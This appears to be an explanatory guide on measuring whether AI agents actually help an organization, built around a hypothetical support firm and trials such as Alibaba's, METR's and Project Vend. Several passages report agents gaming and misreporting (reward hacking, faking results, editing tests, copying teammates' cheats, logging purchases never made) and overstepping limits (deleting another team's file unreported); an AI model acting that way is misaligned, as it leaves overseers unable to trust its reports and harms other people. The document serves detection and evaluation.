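People also report these problems outside tests. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI model labeled 6.0% of them as reward hacking, 2.4% as faked measurements and 1.2% as tampering with tests. Nobody verified the complaints, and the percentages are shares of complaints, not of tasks, so they don't indicate how often agents do these things.

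The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of test runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's models ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a buyer can't judge how often a model cheats by its developer alone.

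Differences that large are surely real, but smaller ones may be due to chance. Gray Swan ran each version of a scenario five times, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It has a written policy on conflicts of interest and publishes the detailed results for free.

### What test scenarios can say about ordinary work

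Gray Swan describes its scenarios as ordinary tasks. In one, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

But a rate of 4.1% in these scenarios doesn't mean that a support agent will cheat in 4.1% of its contacts. A scenario has to give the agent some way to cheat in order to measure cheating, and many customer questions offer no shortcut worth taking. The average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others gets the same 4% score as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. If a firm's daily work resembles that one scenario, the first model could cheat far more than 4% of the time, so Gray Swan's results for the environments most like the firm's own are a better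 guide than the average.

Instructions and surroundings also affect the rate. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took prohibited shortcuts in 12.6% of 475 runs in AISI's cybersecurity tests. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of them cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work.

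Agents may also learn to cheat from each other. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of those who saw it cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat were caught up in cheating again, compared with 32% of those that had not. A firm whose agents share notes should therefore delete any cheat it finds in them, since marking it as wrong may not be enough. It should also check the work of other agents that could have read the notes.

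Published rates help a firm choose between models and decide how closely to check them, but they can't replace testing the agent with the firm's own tools and instructions.

### Give the agent tasks with known results

The support firm can mix test contacts with the real ones. One test customer might complain of paying twice for a $30 order. The correct result is a single $30 refund, which an auditor can confirm in the payment system in seconds without calling anyone. Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed start with a set of questions and agreed answers, then add real cases that experts have reviewed. The firm can easily draw test cases from old support tickets, and it should keep adding new ones so that the team doesn't tune the agent to a familiar list.

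Some of the test tasks should be impossible. A customer could ask for a refund on an order that doesn't exist, or want to stop a parcel that arrived yesterday. The right response is to explain the problem or pass the customer to an employee, so any claim to have completed the task is false. Suppose the agent makes such a claim in 6 of 100 impossible tasks. If about 5% of real contacts are also impossible, the firm can expect

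10,000 × 0.05 × 0.06 = 30

false claims of this kind a month. That is only 0.3% of all contacts, which is why an ordinary audit might find just one of them.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies a related idea to computing tasks. Each task contains a planted shortcut that leaves a detectable trace if the agent takes it. Software can then identify the gaming without relying on human inspectors or AI judges, who can be wrong.

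The third kind of test uses checks that the agent hasn't seen. A software team can keep some of its tests back and run them only after the agent has finished. A program that merely contains the expected answers to the visible tests will fail the hidden ones. However, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests added little for detecting gaming in programming tasks, while an AI judge that read the code was highly effective in clear cases. The study also checked automatically whether the agent had edited the test files. That check is easy to run, and a team should run it on every change. Better still, the agent should have no permission to edit the tests. For the same reason, the support firm's agent shouldn't be able to write to the records that its auditors rely on.

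The firm has to exclude all its test contacts from the 10,000 and warn employees that some customers who reach them may not be real.

### How many cases to check

If an agent games its task in a share r of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases include at least one is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the firm needs

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − r),

rounded up. Gray Swan's rates give an idea of the numbers involved.

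| Share of cases with gaming | Model with this rate in Gray Swan's scenarios | Cases to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | GPT-6.2 Astra | 373 |
| 4.1% | Claude Fable 5.2 | 72 |
| 8.0% | Gemini 4 Neon | 36 |
| 62.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4 |

The support firm's audit of 400 contacts would therefore probably include a case even at the lowest of these rates, but the auditors also have to recognize it. If they recognize only half the cases, they need to check about 750 contacts to have the same chance of finding one at a rate of 0.8%. The formula also assumes that cases occur independently. If agents copy each other, or if one faulty instruction causes all the cases on a single day, the cases will cluster, and a sample drawn from a few days could miss them.

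Finding a case of gaming is also much easier than measuring how common gaming is. If the auditors find one case in a sample of 400, the true rate could be from almost zero to about 1.4%. If they find none, the rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 75 contacts a month, so the firm can't conclude that its agent never does it.

### What an audit of contacts cannot find

Auditors who check whether a customer's problem was solved may not notice harm to somebody else. The person who asked for more storage space got it and would have told the auditors so on the phone, but the team that lost its file would not have been on their list. In the support firm, the agent might solve one customer's problem by sending out the last item in stock, which another customer had already paid for. To find such harm, the firm can take a sample of missing parcels, wrong invoices and complaints, and trace each one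 back to see whether the agent caused it.

The sample also leaves out people who never contacted the firm. Some will have heard that it uses an AI agent and not bothered to write, and others will have left the website before starting a conversation. The sample also misses problems that surface after 14 days, such as a wrong account entry that affects next year's bill.

A random sample will probably also miss very rare disasters. If the agent shows one customer's data to another once in 10,000 contacts, a random sample of 400 has a 4% chance of including a case. For harms that would make the firm pause the agent the same day, the firm needs automatic checks on every contact, such as an alert whenever the agent opens an account that doesn't belong to the customer it is talking to.

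Even a perfect audit would not show how much the agent added. The firm now has good evidence that the agent solved about 4,900 problems in a month, but employees might have solved as many or more.

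## Compare with what would have happened without the agent

An audited success rate of 49% doesn't show how much the agent adds, so the support firm also has to estimate the counterfactual, or what employees would have achieved without it.

### Why before-and-after figures mislead

The easiest way to estimate what would have happened without the agent is to use the result from before the launch. Suppose customers waited 30 hours for a solution last spring and now wait 20. Some of that drop may have other causes, such as new hires or the end of the busy season. Organizations also tend to buy an agent when their problems are at their worst, and a backlog that peaked just before the launch would probably have shrunk anyway.

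Comparing the agent with employees in the same month removes the trend but introduces another problem, because the agent often gets the easier cases. Suppose the agent and the employees are equally good, and each solves 90% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones. If 80% of the agent's contacts are easy but only 30% of the employees' are, the success rates are

agent: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

employees: 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%.

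The 15-point lead comes entirely from the sorting. The employees' rate will also have fallen since the launch, although they work as well as they did before.

People who use a new tool may also differ from those who don't. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 customer-support employees of a large software company, some of whom got an AI assistant. Employees with the assistant resolved 2.5 chats an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. But the first group was already resolving 2.0 an hour before getting the assistant, so the assistant didn't cause 0.3 of the 0.8-chat gap.

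### Half a month's contacts on the old process

Randomly choosing which contacts go to the agent deals with all three problems, because it makes the two groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody recorded.

As the 10,000 contacts arrive over one month, the support firm's software sends half to the agent and half to employees. A customer who writes again about the same problem stays in the same group. After 14 days, the firm checks whether each problem is gone, no matter who solved it.

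| | With the agent | Old process |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Problems solved within 14 days | 3,900 | 4,000 |
| Share solved | 78% | 80% |

The difference is −2 percentage points, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 5,000 + 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 0.016.

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −3.6 to −0.4 points. The agent probably left slightly more customers with their problem.

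The firm had decided to accept a fall of up to one point. The interval includes falls smaller and larger than that, so one month of data isn't enough to tell whether the agent meets the threshold. If the firm continued for six months and the difference stayed at two points, the interval would narrow to between −2.65 and −1.35, and the agent would clearly miss the threshold.

Contacts that the agent passes to an employee must still be counted in the agent's group. Otherwise, the firm would compare only the contacts the agent could handle with everything employees had to handle. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which describes a randomized experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, follows the same rule. It compares support staff who had access to an AI assistant, whether or not they used it, with staff who had no access. Access raised customer ratings but did not change how many customers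 came back with the same issue within three days.

### How many contacts a trial needs

A firm should work out the size of its trial in advance. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77%, using the usual 5% significance level. Each group then needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,940 contacts.

The number of contacts needed rises quickly as the effect gets smaller. To detect a fall of one point, the support firm's limit, the firm would need about 25,600 contacts in each group, or just over five months of its contacts. A trial with 300 in each group would probably show "no significant difference" even if the agent did real harm, and someone might well report that result as proof of safety.

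The firm also has to learn the outcomes. If it split its monthly audit of 400 contacts between the two groups, the margin of error would be about 8 points. Ten-minute calls to all 10,000 customers would take nearly 1,700 hours. The firm could instead send everyone a one-question message and phone only those who don't reply, as long as it tries equally hard to reach customers in both groups.

### Spillover between the groups

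A comparison can be misleading if the agent also affects cases handled without it. The best recent evidence comes from another experiment at Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed 647 support workers for 17 days in August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of them to supervise an AI agent that answered standardized requests and to answer all other chats themselves. The other 345 worked without the agent.

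| Chats | Duration | Customers who returned within seven days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized requests, suitable for the agent | 16.8% shorter | No significant change | 0.412 lower |
| Other requests, answered by people | 1.8% shorter | No significant change | 0.091 higher |
| All chats | 3.2% shorter | No significant change | No significant change |

The second row shows a spillover. Workers with an agent had more attention to give to their other chats, and customers rated those chats higher. If Alibaba had compared the agent's chats with the same workers' other chats, the fall in ratings would have looked like 0.5 points instead of 0.4. Alibaba labeled suitable chats in both groups, so Wang and colleagues could compare those chats between workers with and without an agent.

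Ratings fell by 0.858 points even in chats that the agent finished without help, but these customers were no more likely to return. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the agent communicated. When software detected a frustrated customer and called in a worker, ratings fell by 0.928 points and more customers returned. This last comparison is weaker because the researchers matched these chats with similar ones from the other group, and many of the matched customers may never have become frustrated.

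The agent was an early one and handled only about 6% of chats. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, says of full automation that "the technology is just not there yet." The experiment dates from August 2024, so it can't support that conclusion about the agents of late 2026.

The support firm's trial probably also has a spillover. If the same number of employees handle half as many new contacts, they can take more care over each one. The 80% would then be higher than the old process achieved with all 10,000 contacts, and the agent would look worse than it is. To prevent this, the firm could assign separate employees to the comparison group and keep their workload at its normal level.

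### Randomizing people or teams

If cases affect each other, an organization can assign people or teams to the agent instead of individual cases. Software developers, for example, share code, so an agent that tidies it up for one developer also helps colleagues. Assigning customers makes sense if the agent may affect what they do later. In *When AI Decides*, Wu and colleagues describe such an experiment with nearly one million customers of an online retailer. Some could get a partial refund from an AI system and keep the product, while the others had to return it for a full refund.

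The drawback is that cases in the same cluster tend to resemble each other. An employee who solves most problems in one week will probably do so in the next, so 200 of that employee's contacts carry less information than 200 contacts from different employees. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ (rho) measures how alike they are. Suppose the support firm had assigned 50 employees, each with 200 contacts, and ρ was 0.02. The design effect would be about 5, so the 10,000 contacts would be worth only 2,000. The interval around the two-point fall would then run from about −5.6 to +1.6 points, and the firm couldn't tell whether the agent had helped or harmed. Wang and colleagues clustered their margins of error by worker for this reason, even though they had 680,676 chats.

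Randomization hardly helps with very few teams. There are only six ways to choose two teams out of four, so the two best teams will both be given the agent one time in six. Their group will then do better even if the agent has no effect.

### Staggered rollouts

Many organizations introduce an agent in stages because they can't train everyone at once. The people still waiting can serve as a comparison group, and a method called difference-in-differences subtracts the change in their results from the change in results among people who have the agent.

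Suppose the support firm had started with its northern office. Waiting times there fell from 30 hours to 20, but at the southern office, still without the agent, they fell from 28 to 22. The estimated effect is

(20 − 30) − (22 − 28) = −4 hours,

while a before-and-after figure would credit the agent with all ten.

The comparison assumes that without the agent, both offices would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. The firm can't observe this, but it can check whether their results followed the same trend in the months before the launch. A shared trend supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. The comparison also assumes that the northern office didn't change its behavior in anticipation of the agent, for instance by saving up easy contacts for it. If the effect grows over time, offices that already have the agent become a misleading comparison for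 those that get it later. Economists have developed methods for this case.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied an assistant that was rolled out in stages in late 2020 and early 2021. Only two trainers introduced employees to it, so people in the same team got it at different times. In a simple version of the analysis, the estimated increase in chats resolved per hour was 23.9%. The estimate fell to 15.2% when the researchers compared employees with their own earlier performance and allowed for growing experience. Less experienced and less skilled employees resolved about 30% more chats per hour, while the best employees gained little speed and their quality fell slightly.

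Managers chose who got the assistant first, so the researchers also ran the analysis using the date each team started instead of the date each person did. The results for speed were almost the same, but the gain in chats resolved per hour was larger. The assistant used GPT-3, a very old model, and only suggested replies, so the 15% figure is weak evidence about a current agent that works alone.

The company had also run a small randomized pilot with about 50 employees. But the researchers had no list of who was in its control group, so they had to compare the pilot's users with everyone else.

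### Alternating periods and lasting holdout groups

When an agent serves the whole organization at once, such as one that plans every delivery route, the organization can switch it on in randomly chosen weeks and off in the others. This works only if the agent's effects stop soon after it is switched off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that during outages of the AI assistant, employees were still more productive than before they had it, evidently because they had learned from its suggestions. Comparing periods with and without the assistant would have missed that part of the benefit.

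Longer periods reduce the overlap but leave fewer periods to compare. If each week has its own peculiarities, such as a product recall, eight weeks of data amount to little more than eight observations.

Measuring slow effects requires a holdout group that stays without the agent long enough for them to appear. Alibaba gave its agent to all workers the day after the experiment ended, so it had no comparison group for effects that appeared later. The support firm needs to keep a holdout group for a year to find out whether the agent causes more customers to leave. It should assign each customer, rather than each contact, to a group, because a customer who deals with the agent in March and an employee in June would belong in neither.

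Even a large holdout group may be too small to check a strict limit. Suppose 60,000 customers write to the firm in a year and about 10% of them leave. With a tenth of the customers in the holdout group, the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.5-point increase the firm allows. The firm could detect a serious loss of customers, but to judge a small one it would have to combine this result with a prediction from early measures.

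The old process also has to stay as good as it was. If the firm lets its experienced employees go and leaves the holdout group to temporary staff, the agent will seem to improve every month.

### Developers who felt faster but were slower

Organizations often skip this comparison and ask people how much time AI saves them. A METR trial from early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), is a strong reason not to rely on the answer. METR paid $150 an hour to 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor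 with built-in AI, and the Claude models of the time.

| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

In other words, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers believed it had taken 80. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown may have been very small, but a 20% saving is well outside that range.

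The measured result also depends on the developers' own records of how long they spent on each task. They could keep these records reasonably well, since they only had to note what had happened. To estimate the effect of AI, they had to imagine how long the same task would have taken without it. Random assignment made it possible to measure the effect without relying on that guess.

Their forecasts still helped correct for differences in task difficulty. The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but judging by the forecasts, these tasks seem to have happened to be slightly harder. Adjusting for this reduced the figure to 19%.

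Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to all programming. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. AI might have helped much more with a new project or unfamiliar code.

### Why the follow-up was harder to run

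The 19% figure is out of date, because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who returned from the first trial (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for new developers (−15% to +9%).

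The researchers consider these figures unreliable and think they probably understate how much AI helps. More developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The time spent on tasks was also harder to measure, because developers often did something else while an agent worked.

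A trial can miss most of the benefit of AI if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four. The average saving is 38%, but if the developer keeps those four out of the trial, it will measure a saving of only 10%. This probably already happened to some extent in the first trial, because one participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* about not wanting to risk having to do important or daunting tasks without AI.

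One solution is to give everyone the same task and compare two AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much either model adds to a person working alone. It does suggest that a newer model can make a large difference, at least on one task. A firm deciding whether to upgrade its agent needs this kind of comparison.

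### How many minutes Copilot saved

The British government's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, did not use random assignment. Copilot mostly helps people with individual tasks rather than working as a deployed agent, but organizations often use the same kind of evidence to evaluate agents. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

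Those minutes come from a survey in which users chose a range, from less than five minutes to more than an hour, and the analysts averaged the midpoints. Nobody measured the time saved directly, and there was no comparison group. The trial involved 20,000 employees, but the survey had 7,115 responses. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, while about a fifth of all license holders didn't use it in a typical month, so the survey probably attracted keener users. If everyone who didn't respond saved no time, the average would be about 9 minutes. That is surely too low, but it shows how much the average depends on the people who didn't respond.

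The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) used diaries in which people recorded each task, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The analysts counted the time spent on a task as lost if the person hadn't used Copilot's output or had done the task only because they had Copilot. They also timed 11 people on set tasks, six with Copilot and five without.

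| Task | Hours saved, from diaries | After adjustment | Minutes when timed, with and without Copilot | Accuracy out of 5, with and without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing research or reports | 1.6 | 0.8 | 12.6 and 41.6 | 4.0 and 2.5 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 | 25.0 and 20.6 | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.0 | 10.8 and 18.5 | 1.5 and 5.0 |
| Writing emails | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7.5 and 7.7 | 4.3 and 4.0 |

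The adjustment removed most of the savings from data analysis and all of those from presentations. It may have removed too much, since a task that someone does only because they have Copilot can still be worth doing. Far too few people were timed for those results to be reliable, but they suggest that Copilot was good at summaries, and that people who made slides with it finished sooner but made more mistakes.

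The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. Measuring productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, which collected little data on it, so the result doesn't prove that Copilot was useless. The department gave about 300 of its 1,000 licenses to randomly selected employees but didn't compare them with similar colleagues who weren't selected. That comparison would have amounted to a randomized trial at little extra cost.

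A third evaluation did include a large comparison group. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The analysts adjusted for differences such as job, grade and enthusiasm for AI. But the users had volunteered or been nominated, nobody had measured their work beforehand, and employees again estimated all the times themselves. The 19-minute estimate is better evidence than the earlier 26-minute one, but it doesn't show how much more work the department got done.

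### The ethics and cost of withholding the agent

Nobody knows before the trial which service is better, so people who object that a comparison group unfairly denies some customers a better service are assuming the result. At the support firm, the customers who got the agent were slightly worse off.

The objection is stronger if there is good evidence that the agent prevents serious harm, or if the alternative is no help at all, such as at three in the morning. In those cases, the organization can compare two versions of the agent. If it can't give everyone the agent immediately, it can choose the first users by lottery, which is arguably fairer than letting managers choose. Customers in every group should be able to reach a person in an emergency.

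Employees need protection too. Alibaba normally adjusted workers' pay for quality, but it paid for the agent's chats by number alone, so the lower ratings shouldn't have reduced the supervising workers' pay.

Withholding the agent also means giving up some of its savings. If the agent cuts the cost per contact by the 15% the support firm wants, keeping a tenth of contacts on the old process gives up savings equal to 1.5% of the original total cost. That seems a reasonable price for finding out whether the agent achieves the rest of its savings by serving customers worse. The organization should run its comparison early, because METR's experience suggests that people become less willing to work without AI as it improves.

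### When no comparison is possible

An organization that has already given everyone the agent may still be able to withdraw it from a random tenth of cases, if enough employees remember how to do the work. If that isn't possible, it can project the earlier trend forward, using a year or more of monthly figures from before the agent was introduced. It should choose the projection method before looking at the results, and check it on something the agent could not have affected, such as waiting times for a product it doesn't handle. If those times fell just as much, the agent probably caused little of the improvement.

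Employees can also answer a random sample of old contacts without seeing the agent's replies. A reviewer who doesn't know who wrote each reply can then compare the two sets of replies. This tests the quality of the answers but not how customers would have reacted.

Whatever the method, the result should be a range. When METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it had no identical company without AI to compare with. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most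 of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

The support firm could give a range in the same way if it had never run its trial. It would know that 78% of problems were solved with the agent. If old records and the managers' judgment suggested that employees would have solved between 75% and 83%, the agent's effect would lie between a gain of three percentage points and a loss of five, and the firm couldn't say whether customers were better off.

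## Add up the effect on the organization and decide

In its trial, the support firm solved 78% of problems with the agent and 80% without it. Whether the firm should accept the lower rate depends on how much money the agent saves. Multiplying closed contacts by the cost of an employee's time would probably overstate the savings, because part of a gain on one task often doesn't show up in the organization's accounts.

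### How a gain on one task gets lost

When an agent speeds up one step of the work, the next step may not keep up. Suppose a team's programmers write 10 code changes a day and its reviewers can check up to 12. If an agent doubles the programmers' output to 20, the team can release only two more changes a day, and the review queue grows by eight every day. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) connects this problem to Goldratt's theory of constraints, a management theory that speeding up a step doesn't raise total output if a slower step limits it. The paper cites 2025 data from Faros AI, a software vendor, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more code changes but completed only 21% more tasks, and their reviews took 91% longer.

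Colleagues may also have to correct the work. If an agent saves an employee 50 minutes on a report, but three colleagues each spend 20 minutes finding its mistakes, the organization loses 10 minutes. The employee could still truthfully report a saving in a survey.

Time saved in small pieces is hard to reuse. Twenty employees who each save 15 minutes a day save five hours between them, but none of them can take on another project in 15 minutes. They may do their other work more carefully, which is a benefit but won't lower the wage bill.

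Finally, an agent can shift work to customers. In one month, 1,400 of the support firm's customers had to write again about a problem that its dashboard had counted as resolved. If this took each of them 20 minutes, they spent about 470 hours, none of which appears in the firm's accounts. Some of them would have had to write again even if an employee had handled their problem, so the agent didn't cause all of this extra work.

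### Much more code, slightly more software

The best evidence on how gains shrink from one step to the next comes from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They did not compare adopters with non-users from the same period because many non-users might have been using AI privately.

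Commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 40% with tools that complete code as a developer types, by 140% with the addition of agents that work alongside the developer, and by 180% with agents that work alone. The gains in finished software were much smaller.

| What the researchers counted | Level with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
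| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (code changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to human bottlenecks. They estimate how easily AI's output can replace human effort at the next stage, using a measure that economists call the elasticity of substitution. A value of zero means that one can't replace the other at all, as with left and right shoes, and their estimate is 0.25. For a single stage in which the amount of code, C, and human effort, H, count equally, this gives

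result = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If C and H both start at 1, the result is 1. Doubling the amount of code raises the result by 21%, but even unlimited code would raise it by only 26% unless people also did more. The equal weights are for illustration, and the researchers' model links several such stages. The example still shows why a better coding agent may add little if the organization doesn't also change how it reviews and releases software.

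More releases may not mean more use either. The researchers found that releases of new apps had increased since mid-2025 in four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, by varying amounts. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not risen in any of the four. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which.

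The study is good evidence that coding activity overstates the gain in finished software, but weaker evidence of how much any particular company gained. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and a release with ten new features counts the same as one with a single small fix. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which might bring benefits sooner because customers don't have to discover it.

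### A company that doubled its code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail what can happen between writing code and using it. The paper analyzes 196,212 code changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company that makes customer-support software for other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told developers to use AI to help double the number of merged code changes per engineer within a year.

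The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of this increase. He et al. used difference-in-differences to remove the trend shared with developers whose AI use had not changed, and their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The true figure could be between 46% and a full doubling, depending on how much of the shared increase also came from AI.

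Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, although a public target gave them a reason to. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes rose faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. So the measure did not obviously lose its meaning when it became a target, though the researchers had no data on what the extra code was worth to customers.

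Reviewers had much more to do. The company's total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Since there were so many more changes, about nine times as many as before went without any human review:

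(3.1 × 32%) ÷ 11% ≈ 9.

Automated review covered much of this gap. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem with it. The researchers could not measure outages or how hard the new code will be to maintain, so they could not rule out a slower decline.

Spending on the main AI tool also rose, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That is roughly $19 per change, more than ten times as much as before but still much less than a programmer earns in an hour. The $19 doesn't include reviewers' time, which may cost more.

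### Benefits that arrive late

Evidence about whole companies is much less encouraging than evidence about tasks. Only 37% of respondents in McKinsey's 2026 survey reported any effect of AI on operating profit. One reason may be that many employees spend little time using it. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) cites figures from ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring work, showing that 57% of people who used AI at work spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools. Even if AI made someone three times as productive during that 1%, the person would get only about 2% more done. But ActivTrak's figures would miss much of the benefit of agents that work alone, because nobody needs to have the tool open.

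Benefits may also lag because a company has to reorganize its work first. He and colleagues compare AI with the large investments in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only when companies also changed their workflows, taught new skills and let more employees make decisions. Their results fit this argument. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising with use, while the lightest users gained nothing. The company also rebuilt its review process. But productive developers may have used AI more, so the pattern doesn't prove that more use causes larger gains.

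The argument is plausible, but people can use it to excuse any disappointing project, because nobody can disprove a promised benefit that has no deadline. An organization that expects a delay should specify which change it is waiting for and when it will check again. For example, "Costs will fall by March because we will merge the two evening shifts in January" is much easier to test than "Profits will rise once people get used to the agent." If the firm doesn't merge the shifts, it will know why costs stayed the same.

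### A shop that had to make a profit

An organization that finds intermediate measures too unreliable might judge an agent by profit alone. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, tried this in 2025 by having Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They instructed the agent to "generate profits" and told it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, according to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*. The agent lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes far below cost.

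Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by the end of the second phase, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic had switched to newer models, let the agent see what it had paid for each item, and made it check prices and delivery times before giving a customer a quote.

Anthropic also added another agent as a manager, and discounts then fell by about 80%. But the manager also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the revenue completely. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money in spite of the manager. Measuring profit helped because it included every way of giving money away, whereas discounts alone would have made the manager look like a great success.

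But the reported profit may leave out some costs. The agents needed "a great deal of human support" to stock the shelves and to get out of trouble with customers. Anthropic doesn't state whether it subtracted the cost of this work or of running the models. If a shop makes $300 a week before paying for help, and needs ten hours of it at $40 an hour, it loses $100 a week.

Andon Labs later used agents to run whole stores and cafés. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said he didn't think humans could do much better with the vending machine, but the article that quotes him, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), includes no accounts to support this. In a trial by Fortune's staff, another Andon agent received dozens of requests at once and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the order arrived just in time.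 Anyone relying only on the agent's notes would have called this a success several days too early, and checking only whether the goods arrived would not have revealed that the notes were false.

In December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which three current models had to invent businesses and sell to real customers. Each model ran five businesses. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the rules gave each business $1,000 and 77 hours.

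| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
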